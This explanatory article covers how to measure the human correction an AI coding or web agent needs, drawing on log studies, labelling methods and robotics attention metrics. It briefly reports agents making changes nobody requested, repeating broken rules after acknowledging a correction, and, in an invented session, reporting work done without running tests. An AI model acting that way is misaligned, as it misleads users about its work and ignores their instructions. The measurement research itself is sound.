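# Measuring how much human correction an AI agent needs during a session

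## What a correction is, and a session to measure

Correction burden is the time, attention and effort that a person spends noticing an AI agent's errors, correcting them, and correcting them again when they recur. An agent here is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as reading and editing files, running commands, checking the results and reporting back. Much of the evidence comes from coding agents such as Claude Code, because programmers use them heavily and the software can record what the person typed and what the agent did.

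Tests of agents mostly score the end result. Suppose two agents each add an export button to a web application, and both versions pass every test, so both agents get full marks. With one agent, the person typed the request, read the result and accepted it. With the other, the person stopped the work once, said twice that a certain file was off limits, and sent the agent back to run the tests. The scores don't reflect this difference in effort. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to measure the user's effort alongside correctness, and *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) scores sessions on both for the same reason.

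### Sessions, turns and opportunities

A session is one continuous piece of work between a person and an agent, from the opening request until the person stops. Logs may split a session into several chats. According to *Programming by Chat* (2026), an analysis of 11,579 sessions in code editors, developers start new chats to refresh the agent's context while continuing the same task. Anyone who counts corrections separately in each chat will then mistake the second round of a correction for a first one.

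A turn is one message from the person and everything the agent does in response. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same unit for its collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions. Turns vary too much in length to be a good measure of time. The median Claude Code turn in that collection lasts about 20 seconds, but one in a thousand lasts 55 minutes or more. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, also saw the tool's longest turns grow from under 25 minutes to over 45 in little more than three months, then shrink somewhat. A person who makes one correction every four turns could therefore be very busy or mostly idle.

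A standing instruction, such as "run the tests before reporting that you are done", is meant to hold for the whole session. Programmers often put these in a context file, a text file with a name like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the agent's software loads when the session starts. Other standing instructions start as corrections. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns corrections into lasting rules. The tool has to separate corrections that should persist ("clean temporary files before finishing") from those that concern only the current task.

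An opportunity is a point in the session at which a standing instruction applies, so the agent can either follow it or break it. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) has about the clearest example. McMillan told Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". Each such function is one opportunity, and the compliance rate is the share of these functions that have the comment. The study collected 16,050 observations across 1,650 sessions. When McMillan left the instruction out, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions, so its presence elsewhere is very unlikely to be chance.

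Most instructions are messier, and checking them everywhere can inflate compliance scores. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) describes small automatic checks written for thousands of instructions in real context files and run on agents' commits, which are saved sets of changes. Such checks usually report compliance whenever they find no violation. A check for a Python naming rule would pass a commit that touches only a settings file, so an agent that never wrote any Python would score 100%. Voria and colleagues therefore excluded every pair of instruction and commit in which the instruction had nothing to apply to.

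The remaining sample can be small. Half of the evaluated instructions had three or fewer applicable commits, and about a quarter had exactly one, which forces the rate to 0% or 100%. A single session has the same problem, so it is worth printing the counts next to any percentage.

Sometimes nobody can tell whether the agent complied. Voria and colleagues note that "Run the linter" is a clear instruction, but the finished files don't show whether the agent ran the linter, a program that checks code for style and common mistakes. Checking that requires the record of commands. The checks in *TellOnce* return one of four verdicts: satisfied, violated, not applicable or unknown. Zhou and colleagues do not count "unknown" as compliance, which seems right, since otherwise an agent would look more obedient when its records were worse.

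### Telling corrections from other messages

A correction is a message or action that shows the person thinks the agent's work is wrong or not what they asked for, and wants it changed. "You installed that with npm; this project uses pnpm" is a correction. Reverting the agent's edit by hand is also a correction, though it may not appear in the conversation.

Most messages in a session do something other than correct the agent. "Now add a date filter to the export" is a new requirement, and "On second thought, make it a spreadsheet" is a change of mind. "Yes, keep the old column names" answers a question from the agent. "Looks good, go on" is an approval, and so is a click on an approval prompt, which lets the person allow or refuse one action by the agent. Roboticists made a similar distinction long ago, using "intervention" only for unplanned interactions.

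New requirements are easy to mistake for corrections because both come right after the agent has delivered something. *Programming by Chat* describes developers as specifying little of their work at the start and adding the rest through successive instructions, so a long session may only mean that the person had many requests.

Changes of mind are harder to classify, and the published labels for them differ from the definition above. The codebook of Baumann and colleagues labels them "correction" (for example, "on second thought, skip the tests"), along with messages that supply missing context. This is reasonable for a study of friction, since the person is redirecting the agent either way. But using these labels to measure how much correction an agent needs would count the person's changes of mind against the agent.

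The same team draws a sharper distinction elsewhere, when it sorts users into types. An "expert nitpicker" corrects how the agent carries out a stable goal, and a "mind changer" revises the goal itself. This helps but doesn't settle every case, because people also change their minds about how the work should be done (tabs, then spaces), and agents also misunderstand the goal. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that took a request for pagination to mean infinite scroll when the developer wanted numbered pages. The developer's complaint is a correction, even if a fuller request would have prevented it. A better test is whether the work fitted what the person had requested or plainly meant when the agent acted. If it did, the later message is not a correction, even if it sounds annoyed.

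A single message can both correct the agent and add a requirement, as in "Wrong package manager again, use pnpm, and add a date filter while you're in there." Giving it only one label would lose either the correction or the requirement, so Wu and colleagues allow several labels per message. Under their scheme, this message counts as one correction and one new requirement. Its length is a poor measure of the effort the correction alone took.

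### From error to compliance

A correction is what a person says or does in response to an agent's error. The person must first notice the error, and the agent must then comply, both immediately and at later opportunities. The process can fail at any of these steps.

It is mostly up to the person to notice when an agent needs correcting. In robotics, where the machine can often call for help, *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction*, by Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues, divides an operator's response time into the time taken to deliver the robot's request, notice it, understand the situation and plan, and carry out the fix. A coding agent that breaks an instruction usually sends no request. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. McMillan points out that without supporting tools such as automatic checks, a missed instruction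 may go unnoticed.

A developer who notices an error may fix the line without telling the agent, which leaves no correction that anyone can count. Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 sessions and could identify an error only if the developer pushed back in the conversation, so their data omit silent repairs and unnoticed errors. They report that only 9% of the episodes had a visible resolution. Of those resolutions, 91% came after explicit pushback by the developer and 3% came from the agent correcting itself. The method partly explains this gap, because an error that the agent fixes before the developer complains is unlikely to enter the data.

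People complain most about the last link. Zhou and colleagues observed agents that acknowledged a correction, or repeated the rule in their own plan, and then delivered work that broke it. Evidence of compliance therefore comes from what the agent does the next time the rule applies, not from its apology.

Three quantities tie the chain to the count. The error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities. The detection rate is the share of those errors that the person notices and corrects. It follows that

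corrections = opportunities × error rate × detection rate

This is true by arithmetic, because the errors and the opportunities cancel out. It is useful because the factors depend on different things. How often an instruction applies depends on the work, how often the agent breaks it depends largely on the agent, and how often a breach leads to a correction depends largely on the person. If corrections fall by half, the agent may have improved, or the person may have stopped checking the agent's work.

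The identity assumes one correction per error, so two complaints about the same breach count as one correction. It also assumes that every correction answers a real error. If the person scolds the agent for skipping tests that it did run, the left side increases but the right side doesn't. Finally, the identity covers only instructions whose opportunities someone has listed. The complaint about infinite scroll counts toward the total burden, but not toward a tally of standing instructions.

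### Agent A's session

The following session is invented. No real person or agent produced it, and its numbers are chosen to be easy to work with.

A programmer works with agent A for 60 minutes. The session has 20 turns, and the software shows 40 approval prompts, an average of one every 90 seconds. Beforehand, the programmer writes down three standing instructions: the agent must use the project's package manager (the program that installs outside code libraries), run the tests before reporting that it is done, and leave alone the interface file, which other parts of the program depend on.

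| Standing instruction | Opportunities (at turns) | Errors | Corrections (for errors at turns) | Missed errors (at turns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the project's package manager | 6 (2, 5, 8, 11, 14, 18) | 2 | 2 (2, 5) | 0 |
| Run the tests before reporting done | 5 (4, 7, 10, 15, 19) | 3 | 2 (4, 10) | 1 (15) |
| Leave the interface file alone | 4 (3, 9, 13, 17) | 1 | 1 (9) | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

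The table follows two conventions. A correction counts at the turn in which the agent made the error, even if the programmer types it at the start of the next turn. A prohibition applies only where the work gives the agent some occasion to break it. Agent A could edit the interface file at any turn, but only turns 3, 9, 13 and 17 involve code close enough to that file to make the edit likely. Choosing these turns is a judgement, and a looser standard would count more turns as opportunities and lower the error rate.

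Agent A makes an error on 6 of its 15 opportunities, an error rate of 0.40. The programmer corrects 5 of the 6 errors, a detection rate of 0.83. The identity gives 15 × 0.40 × 0.83 = 5 corrections, after rounding.

All of this is plausible. Tang and colleagues found that broken explicit constraints were the most common kind of failure, at 38% of 16,118 episodes. Twenty turns is long for a session, since the median in their data was 5 user messages for command-line agents and 3 for agents in a code editor, but one in twenty command-line sessions ran to about 59 or more. The error rate is high but realistic. When Zhou and colleagues gave six models a full set of written rules, the models broke 45% of the applicable ones on average. Those rules came from cases in which users had already had to correct an agent, so models may well break everyday instructions less often.

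Turn 15 matters most for the measurement. Agent A reports that it is done but has not run the tests, and the programmer, who corrected the same fault at turns 4 and 10, does not correct it this time. The table can list that error only because the session is invented. Someone who counted errors from the programmer's corrections alone would find 5 errors and 5 corrections, which gives an error rate of 0.33 and a detection rate of 100%. The identity would still hold: 15 × 0.33 × 1.00 = 5.

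## Finding and counting corrections in session records

To count corrections, a researcher needs a record of what the person typed, what the agent did, and when. Baumann and colleagues got their records from developers who had installed Entire, an open-source tool that saves the transcript of each coding session and links it to the resulting commits. By September 2026, the collection covered 589 users and more than 700 public repositories, with 229,000 user messages and 2 million agent actions.

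The link to commits is useful because it shows which of the agent's lines the developer kept, but the collection misses sessions in which the developer threw away everything the agent did and so committed nothing. If 20% of all sessions had ended this way and scored zero for success, the average success rating would drop from 73 to 59 out of 100. The effect on a correction count is harder to guess, since some people give up after one bad answer and others after the tenth correction.

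The developers in the collection are also unusual because they are early adopters of a new tool, work in public, and volunteered to share their sessions. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. Between the April and September versions of the data, the share of agent-written code that reached a commit rose from 44% to 59%. Agents may have improved over those months, but the number of repositories also more than tripled, so part of the change may reflect different people doing different work.

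Some corrections never appear in a session log. When a reviewer sends back an agent's code, for example, the correction happens outside the session, often on another day. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied work records from 718 firms and found that after firms adopted AI agents, a larger share of code updates needed revisions in code review, and reviewers left more comments.

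### Marking interruptions

Interruptions are easy to count because the software writes a line to the log whenever a person stops the agent mid-turn. A script can count those lines without interpreting what the person meant. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues analyzed, users interrupted 4.5% of turns.

An interruption usually comes with a message, and the two count together as one correction. In one of the team's examples, a developer asked for a change to a README file (a project's introductory page), and the agent started running installation commands. The developer stopped it and resent the original request word for word. A script that counts interruptions and messages separately would record two corrections here instead of one.

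The reverse mistake is to treat every interruption as a correction. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) breaks down why people interrupt Claude Code, based on 500,000 interruptions that Claude read in context and grouped by reason. The last column below shows whether each reason counts as a correction under the definition used here.

| Reason for interrupting | Share of interruptions | A correction? |
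|---|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Often |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | Sometimes |
| The person had enough help to continue alone | 7% | No |
| The person wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% | No |
| To change requirements mid-task | 5% | No |

These reasons cover 68% of interruptions, and the rest fall into smaller groups that Anthropic doesn't list. The top row mixes corrections with context the person forgot to give. So a raw interruption count probably overstates how often people stop the agent because its work is wrong.

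The timing of an interruption helps show how much work was wasted. Claude Code can draft a plan and present it before touching any files. Baumann and colleagues found that presenting a plan was the agent's last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns, although it makes up only 0.1% of all actions. People evidently read the plan, dislike something and redirect the agent before it has written any code. Correcting the agent then wastes much less work than correcting it forty minutes into the task, but both add one to the count.

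### Labelling the other messages

Most corrections arrive as ordinary messages after the agent has finished its turn, and someone has to read them. The usual tool is a codebook, a written set of categories with examples and rules for hard cases. Baumann and colleagues sort each message into one of four classes:

- a correction, such as "you changed the wrong file"
- a rejection, such as "undo that", which gives no reason or alternative
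- a failure report, such as "the tests are failing"
- everything else, including new tasks, questions and routine requests like "change the button color to blue"

The first three together make up pushback. The labeller sees the whole conversation up to the message, which matters because a user who writes "no" may be rejecting the agent's work or answering its question.

Two of the researchers wrote the codebook by discussing ten messages until they agreed on every label. Then each labelled the same 90 more messages alone. They chose the same class for 80 of the 90 and agreed on whether the message was pushback for 85.

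Raw agreement flatters the labellers, because two people guessing at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the yes-or-no question, observed agreement was 0.944 and chance agreement was about 0.50, so kappa was 0.89. For the four classes, kappa was 0.83. Both figures are high, so people who know this codebook can apply it consistently. But the two labellers had written the codebook, and people new to it might agree less often.

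The 229,000 messages were too many to label by hand, so the two researchers tested language models as labellers, using the 100 labels they had agreed on after settling their disagreements. They chose Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, which matched the human label for 67% of messages when choosing among the four classes and 79% when only separating pushback from everything else. GPT-5.4 did better, at 74% and 83%, but it cost too much to run because the labeller must reread the transcript for every message.

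The 79% figure is a rough estimate. With 100 test messages, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. The team also chose the model and the wording of its instructions based on scores on those same 100 messages, which tends to inflate the final score slightly.

### How labelling errors bias the rate

A labeller with 79% accuracy gets about one message in five wrong. Whether this matters depends on which way the errors go. Let p be the true share of turns with pushback, s the share of those that the labeller catches, and f the share of other turns that it wrongly flags. Then

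observed rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

False alarms by the labeller raise the measured rate of pushback, and misses lower it. Baumann and colleagues report pushback after 45.7% of turns, but a fifth of the labels are wrong. If all of these errors were false alarms, the true rate would be about 25%, and if all were misses, it would be about 67%. Neither extreme is likely. If there were equal numbers of each, the errors would cancel and 45.7% would be right.

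The bias is worse for agents that need little correction. Agent A's session had 5 corrections in 20 turns. A labeller that is right 79% of the time, on both corrections and other turns, will on average catch 4 of the 5 corrections and wrongly flag 3 of the other 15 turns, for a total of about 7. If another agent needed only 1 correction in 20 turns, the same labeller would report about 5. Agent A needed five times as much correction as the other agent, but its labelled count is only about one and a half times as high.

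As agents improve, false alarms will therefore make up more and more of the count, and real progress will look smaller than it is. The remedy is to label a few hundred messages by hand, estimate s and f separately, and solve for the true rate:

p = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

This works only if s and f are the same across the sessions being compared, which may not be true. For example, a labeller that labels blunt messages as complaints will make the agent with blunter users look worse.

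Even a perfect labeller would report too many corrections by the definition used here, since the codebook includes changes of mind.

### What the coding logs show

Subject to those cautions, pushback and interruptions together affect 50.2% of turns in the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied. Interruptions account for about one in eleven of these turns, so a study that counts only interruptions will miss most corrections. The rates stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026.

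How often users push back depends heavily on the kind of work. When the team grouped messages by topic, work on the visible parts of applications drew pushback 74% of the time. One reason may be that people find it hard to describe a layout until they see the wrong one. If so, many of these messages refine a request more than they correct an error. A fair comparison of two agents requires similar work, because otherwise the agent that does more page design will look worse.

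The researchers assigned each session to one of three user types or to "other". The types are the expert nitpicker and mind changer described earlier, and the "vague requester", who gives broad instructions and leaves the decisions to the agent. Expert nitpickers are the most common type. Mind changers account for only 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, and 8.0% of the others. This suggests that changes of mind are a modest part of the pushback, but a person can change their mind once without being labelled a mind changer. The user-type labels are also less reliable than those for pushback, with a kappa of 0.66 between the human labellers.

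The commits help the researchers find silent corrections, since they can trace each line the agent wrote and see whether it survived. The researchers also divide sessions by who wrote the committed code, and they call sessions "vibe coding" when the agent wrote at least 99% of it.

| Who wrote the committed code | Share of sessions | Agent's lines that reached a commit | Same, leaving out lines the agent itself replaced |
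|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 25.0% | – | – |
| Human and agent together | 33.9% | 55.9% | 62.6% |
| Agent almost entirely (vibe coding) | 41.1% | 65.0% | 69.9% |

Most of the lost code disappeared because the developer chose not to commit it. The team checked 100 such deletions by hand, and in 92 of them the code did not come back in any form. Much of this rejected work may never have prompted a complaint in the conversation.

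People in vibe coding sessions may have looked less closely at the agent's work, as Baumann and colleagues acknowledge, so the higher survival rate in those sessions does not show that the agent did better work. The survival figures also cover only the 48% of sessions that the team could match clearly to particular commits.

### Experience changes how people correct

Anthropic's study draws on ordinary Claude Code use, not just volunteers, and follows people as they gain experience. New users, with around 10 sessions, interrupt in 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupt in around 9%.

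This could look as if the agent gets worse the longer people use it. The likelier explanation is that they supervise it differently. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, and a new user who refuses a bad action has no need to interrupt it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switch these prompts off entirely in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions that has risen to over 40%, and people step in when they see something going wrong. A count of interruptions alone will therefore miss the new users' corrections, so it makes sense to add refusals at approval prompts to the count. (How carefully people read those prompts is a separate matter.)

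Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more input. The people who reach 750 sessions are those who kept using the tool, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

In the same study, however, interventions among Anthropic's own employees fell 39%, from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Together, these changes are decent evidence that the agent needed less help.

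This evidence isn't conclusive. The 3.3 interventions are an average per session, so the average would also have fallen if employees had switched to shorter sessions. The success rate covers only the hardest class of tasks, while the intervention average covers sessions of every kind. Claude also judged how complex each task was and whether it had succeeded.

### Why the studies disagree about questions

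An agent that asks a question at the right moment can save the person a correction, but the two studies conflict on whether agents ask more often than users interrupt. In the volunteers' sessions, the agent asked questions in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. Anthropic reports that the agent asks more often than users interrupt, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

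Much of the gap probably comes from what each team counted as a question. Claude Code has a tool for asking the user multiple-choice questions, which Baumann and colleagues use to illustrate their category. The whole collection contains 8,601 calls to this tool and 229,000 user messages, a ratio close to their 3%. But an agent can also end its turn with a plain-text question, such as "Should I update the old tests too?", which looks like any other finished turn in the log.

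Anthropic instead had Claude read completed turns and judge why the agent had stopped. The reasons include offering a choice between approaches (35%), gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%) and asking for a password or other access (12%). The agent could make many of these stops without calling a special tool, so this method should find more of them than counting tool calls would.

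The mix of work may add to the difference. In the volunteers' sessions, agents asked questions in 6.8% of turns when the request was to write or change code, and in 2.7% when it was to explain or test code. Anthropic's data also end in early 2026, while the volunteers' sessions run through September. Both figures can be right, but a table that includes both needs a note on what counts as a question.

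### Web agents: counting steps

Counting corrections works somewhat differently for agents that use websites, because the person can take over the mouse and keyboard. *CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser tool in which the agent proposes each next step and the user can pause the agent, reject the step or take a different one. In case studies on five common websites, people and agents together completed 95% of tasks, and people performed 15.2% of the steps.

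The share of steps measures how much of the work the person did. It doesn't count the time the person spent watching, ready to step in, while the agent did the other 84.8% of the steps.

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, used the same tool to record 20 people doing 20 tasks each. Half of the tasks were standard ones, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami within a budget, and half were the participants' own. The researchers define an intervention as an unbroken run of steps taken by the person, and they derive several measures from it:

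- frequency: the number of interventions divided by all steps
- intensity: the person's steps divided by the agent's steps
- position: how far through the task the person's steps fall, on average
- handback rate: the share of interventions after which the agent acts again

Suppose a task takes ten steps, and the person does steps 4, 5 and 10. Steps 4 and 5 count as one intervention and step 10 as another, so the frequency is 2/10, or 20%. The intensity is the person's three steps divided by the agent's seven, or 43%. The agent resumes after step 5 but not after step 10, so the handback rate is 50%. The person's share of all steps is 30%, which is easy to confuse with the frequency or the intensity when comparing studies.

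The paper itself shows how easily that happens. It reports an intensity of about 22% for the standard tasks and 16% for the participants' own tasks, but its average step counts put the person's share of all steps at 18% and 13%. Its overall totals, 1,476 human steps and 2,748 agent steps, would put that share at 35%, which doesn't fit the averages. These data are safest to use for comparing the participants with one another.

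That comparison produced four patterns. "Hands-off" users rarely intervened. "Takeover" users also rarely intervened, usually did so late, and then finished the task themselves. "Hands-on" users intervened often and traded control back and forth. "Collaborative" users made short, fairly early interventions and nearly always returned control. The four groups came from only twenty people, and the researchers set the number of groups in advance, so other users may not fit this scheme.

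Counting interventions alone doesn't distinguish a takeover user, who has given up on the agent, from a collaborative user, who has corrected it and let it continue. Each might intervene once in a task, but their handback rates would differ.

The participants' reasons for intervening also need sorting. When the agent clicked the wrong thing or got stuck in a loop, the person's response was plainly a correction. When the agent's choice went against the person's preferences, the response was a correction if the person had already stated the preference, such as a $100 limit on shoes. If the person only thought of a preferred toothpaste brand after seeing the agent's choice, it was a new requirement. People also stepped in to get past captchas or awkward menus that the agent couldn't handle. These are interventions because the person had to act to keep the task going, but the agent may not have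 broken any instruction.

### Looking for errors in the agent's behavior

All of these methods depend on the person reacting. The alternative is to search the record for errors directly, whether or not anyone complained. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) did this at Meta, where thousands of developers use a coding agent inside their editor. They read hundreds of sessions that users had marked with a "Dislike" to find out what had gone wrong, then built language-model classifiers to look for the same faults in 42,807 sampled records of the agent's work.

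| Fault | Share of records |
|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 15.95% |
| Made changes nobody requested | 6.62% |
| Got stuck in a loop | 5.21% |
| Kept failing to use its tools properly | 14.02% |
| At least one of these | 29.2% |

The team groups the first two rows as "specification drift". These rows correspond most closely to broken instructions and are the most likely to need a correction from the person. A failed tool call may just delay the work if the agent eventually gets it right.

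Nanda and colleagues required the classifiers to have a precision of at least 80%, meaning that no more than one flagged record in five could be a false alarm. Precision doesn't measure how many faults a classifier misses, so 29.2% could be too low as well as too high. Because the categories came from sessions that users had disliked, there might be no category for a type of error that users never notice.

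The same system also tries to fix the errors. When it detects a fault, it adds a note with advice to the agent's instructions, which the user doesn't see. The agent recovered in about 91% of single-fault cases, judged over the next 15 steps. That figure favors the system because it excludes conversations that needed more than one note, where the recovery rate was about 80%.

The better evidence comes from a 15-day experiment on live traffic, with the system on for half the traffic and off for the other half. Engineers intervened less per session when the system was on, and the difference was statistically significant. Since both halves ran at the same time, a change in users or tasks can't easily explain the drop. The result also means that a correction count measures the agent together with the software around it, so two products could run the same language model and need quite different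 amounts of correction.

### Choosing a denominator

Turning a count of corrections into a rate requires a denominator. Agent A's session had 5 corrections, and the rate can vary widely depending on which denominator is used.

| Denominator | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 5 / 20 | 25% |
| Opportunities | 5 / 15 | 33% |
| Hours | 5 / 1 | 5 per hour |
| Finished pieces of work with any correction | 3 / 5 | 60% |
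| Sessions with any correction | 1 / 1 | 100% |

The rate per turn is the easiest to calculate, and both of the large log studies use it, but it depends on how long the person makes each turn. If the programmer had put the same requests into 10 longer messages and made the same 5 corrections, the rate would have been 50% with no change in the agent. The 25% also isn't comparable with the 45.7% from the volunteers' sessions, because the latter figure includes failure reports and changes of mind.

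Counting corrections per opportunity, meaning each time an instruction applied, is the fairest basis for comparing agents, because the number of opportunities doesn't depend on how the person split up the work. It is also the most laborious, since somebody has to list the opportunities first.

The hourly rate shows how often a person has to correct the agent while working with it. Anthropic reports in a later study that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which would mean 100 corrections a week at agent A's rate. But an hourly rate makes faster agents look worse. An agent that did the same work with the same errors in half the time would score 10 per hour instead of 5, although the person would have made no more corrections and finished sooner.

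For the fourth row, each report of "done" counts as the end of a piece of work. Agent A reported "done" at turns 4, 7, 10, 15 and 19. The first three pieces each needed at least one correction. The last two got none, though the programmer let the skipped test run pass in the fourth.

Google DeepMind published a figure of this type in October 2026. About 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to the Decrypt article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. A rate per finished change helps show how much work an agent can complete alone, but it doesn't distinguish a change that took one short remark from one that took an afternoon of arguing. The 88% figure also doesn't estimate how often the lab's agents make errors, since a person who contributes code or gives direction may have found nothing wrong.

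The share of sessions with at least one correction is an even cruder measure, because it rises with session length. If an agent had a 5% chance of needing a correction at each turn, independently of the others, then 64% of its 20-turn sessions would include one, but only 10% of its 2-turn sessions. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, similarly reports that about 7% of chats in its Auto-review mode lead to at least one interruption. By "interruption" Cursor means that the software stops to consult the person, which is the opposite of how the word is used here.

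Some measures also give corrections different weights, as SWE-Together does with corrections and milder nudges. Weighting doesn't remove the need to choose a denominator.

Correction rates from more than one session can be averaged in two ways. Suppose the programmer has a second session with agent A that lasts 2 turns and needs no corrections. Pooling all the turns gives 5 corrections in 22 turns, or 23%, which describes a typical turn but is dominated by long sessions. Averaging the two sessions' rates gives 12.5%, which describes a typical session but gives a two-turn session as much weight as an hour-long one. Neither figure accounts for the similarity between one person's sessions. The 229,000 messages from volunteers came from 589 people, an average of almost 390 each, so the margin of error should reflect the number of people, not messages.

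## How much time and attention corrections take

Two corrections can take very different amounts of a programmer's time and attention. "Use pnpm, not npm" takes five seconds to type, and the programmer probably spotted the mistake at a glance. "The export drops customers who share a name" is about as short, but the programmer may have read code for half an hour before typing it. Each adds one to the correction count, so if an agent stops making the five-second mistakes but keeps making the half-hour ones, the count could fall sharply while the time and attention spent on corrections hardly change.

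Measuring the minutes a person spends on corrections is better than counting corrections, but someone has to decide which minutes to include. The person reads the agent's work, works out what went wrong, decides what to ask for, types it, and then tries to remember what they were doing before. Logs capture the typing well but the other steps poorly. Roboticists had the same problem long before coding agents existed, and their measures can be applied to these agents with some care.

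### Attention demand and fan-out

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich examine how much of a person's attention a robot uses. They imagine a simple robot that drives in whatever direction the person chooses until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. The person can ignore the robot for a while after each instruction, but the longer the person ignores it, the more likely it is to have stopped.

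Neglect tolerance (NT) is the time a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction effort (IE) is, roughly, the time the person then spends getting it going again. The robot's life is a cycle of these two, so the share of the cycle that needs the person is

attention demand = IE / (IE + NT)

The rest is the person's free time:

free time = 1 − attention demand

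Someone with free time could use it to run more robots. If each robot needs a sixth of a person's attention, one person can run six. Olsen and Goodrich call this number fan-out:

fan-out = 1 / attention demand = (IE + NT) / IE

Suppose each of the five corrections in agent A's invented session took the programmer 2 minutes. That makes 10 minutes of attention in a 60-minute session, or 2 minutes of interaction for every 10 minutes of neglect. The attention demand is 2/12, or 1/6, and the fan-out is 6.

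The session also had 40 approval prompts. If each took 15 seconds to read and answer, they add another 10 minutes.

| | Corrections only | Corrections and approval prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Times the agent needed the person | 5 | 45 |
| Total attention | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Average stretch without attention | 10 minutes | 53 seconds |
| Attention demand | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Free time | 5/6 | 2/3 |
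| Fan-out | 6 | 3 |

The prompts take as much time as the corrections, although they wouldn't be counted as corrections. They also split the programmer's remaining 40 free minutes into stretches that average 53 seconds, which is too short to do much in. Attention demand and fan-out depend only on the ratio of IE to NT, so they don't reflect how short the stretches are. The average length of a free stretch is worth reporting alongside them.

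Even the right-hand column leaves out ordinary reading. If the programmer also spent 30 seconds reading each of the agent's 20 reports, that would add 10 minutes, giving an attention demand of 1/2 and a fan-out of 2. Whether this reading belongs in the correction burden is debatable, because some of it is how the programmer finds errors and some of it the programmer would want to do even with a perfect agent.

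The calculation also makes agent A look better than it is, because it counts every minute without attention as useful work, even though the agent spent some of those minutes building on its own mistakes. If the agent wasted 10 of the 50 unattended minutes in the left-hand column, NT would fall to 8 minutes per correction and the fan-out to 5.

### Why six agents would be too many

A fan-out of 6 means that the programmer could attend to six agents like A in rotation, giving each one 2 minutes in every 12. This would leave no slack, and it assumes that the agents need help one at a time. In practice, two would often need help at once, and one would have to wait.

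More seriously, IE tends to grow as the person takes on more robots. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into four parts: choosing which robot to help, getting back into its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing that as an instruction. With a single coding agent, choosing takes no time and the programmer may remember the situation well. With six, the programmer has to work out which one is stuck and reread what it was doing. If this raises the time per correction from 2 minutes to 4, the fan-out falls from 6 to 3.5. Olsen and Goodrich think that getting back into a robot's situation probably limits fan-out the most, however capable the robots are.

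Researchers can also measure fan-out by experiment. They can give people more and more robots until the team stops getting more done, but this takes many trials. Another method, which takes fewer trials, is to give each person more robots than they can handle and count, at regular intervals, how many are doing useful work.

The less demanding method gives a slightly different number. In a later paper, *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood divide a robot's activity time by the person's interaction time. Activity time is how long the robot makes progress after an instruction, and it may overlap with the interaction, as when a car moves while its driver steers. A coding agent usually waits while the programmer writes a correction, so Agent A would have 10 minutes of activity for 2 minutes of interaction, and a fan-out of 5. Both answers are right because the programmer has six agents in rotation,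 with five working and one waiting for attention at any time.

### Measuring neglect in real use

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without any users. They placed a simulated robot at random, gave it a random goal, and timed it until it arrived or got stuck. The resulting times were consistently too high. Videotapes showed that real users redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end, well before it stopped. Users also gave it shorter tasks than it could manage, because they didn't trust it with longer ones. Neglect times estimated from coding agents running unattended on benchmarks would probably be too high for the same reasons.

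Timing robots in actual use solves this but makes the measure depend on the user. If a nervous programmer checks an excellent agent every two minutes, its measured neglect tolerance will be low. Experienced Claude Code users turn off approval prompts more often than new users, which would raise the measured neglect tolerance without any change in the agent.

Olsen and Goodrich also warn that a robot's neglect tolerance rises if the robot moves more slowly, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. The same would happen if agent A did the same work at half the speed, with the same five corrections. The unattended time would double to 100 minutes, attention demand would fall from 1/6 to 1/11, and fan-out would rise from 6 to 11. But the programmer would still spend 10 minutes on corrections and would wait 50 minutes longer for the result. It therefore makes sense to report the minutes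 of attention per finished piece of work as well as the ratio.

Effort can also shift to work that nobody measures. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that could work alone for a long time if its user wrote the instructions in formal logic, but writing them would take so long that the user would be worse off. They make the same point about engineers who keep reprogramming an "autonomous" robot. A programmer who spends an afternoon polishing a context file so that the agent needs fewer corrections does something similar. The afternoon may well be worth it, since the file lasts for many sessions, but that time should still be counted.

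### Measuring free time with a second task

Nobody can see directly whether a person at a screen is supervising or daydreaming, so Olsen and Goodrich propose giving the person a second task. In their example, the user guides a robot past some trees and counts the bullfinches nesting in them. The robot has a fixed top speed, so a better interface won't get it to its target much sooner, but it may leave the user time to find more birds. If the user counts more birds and the robot arrives no later, the robot needed less attention.

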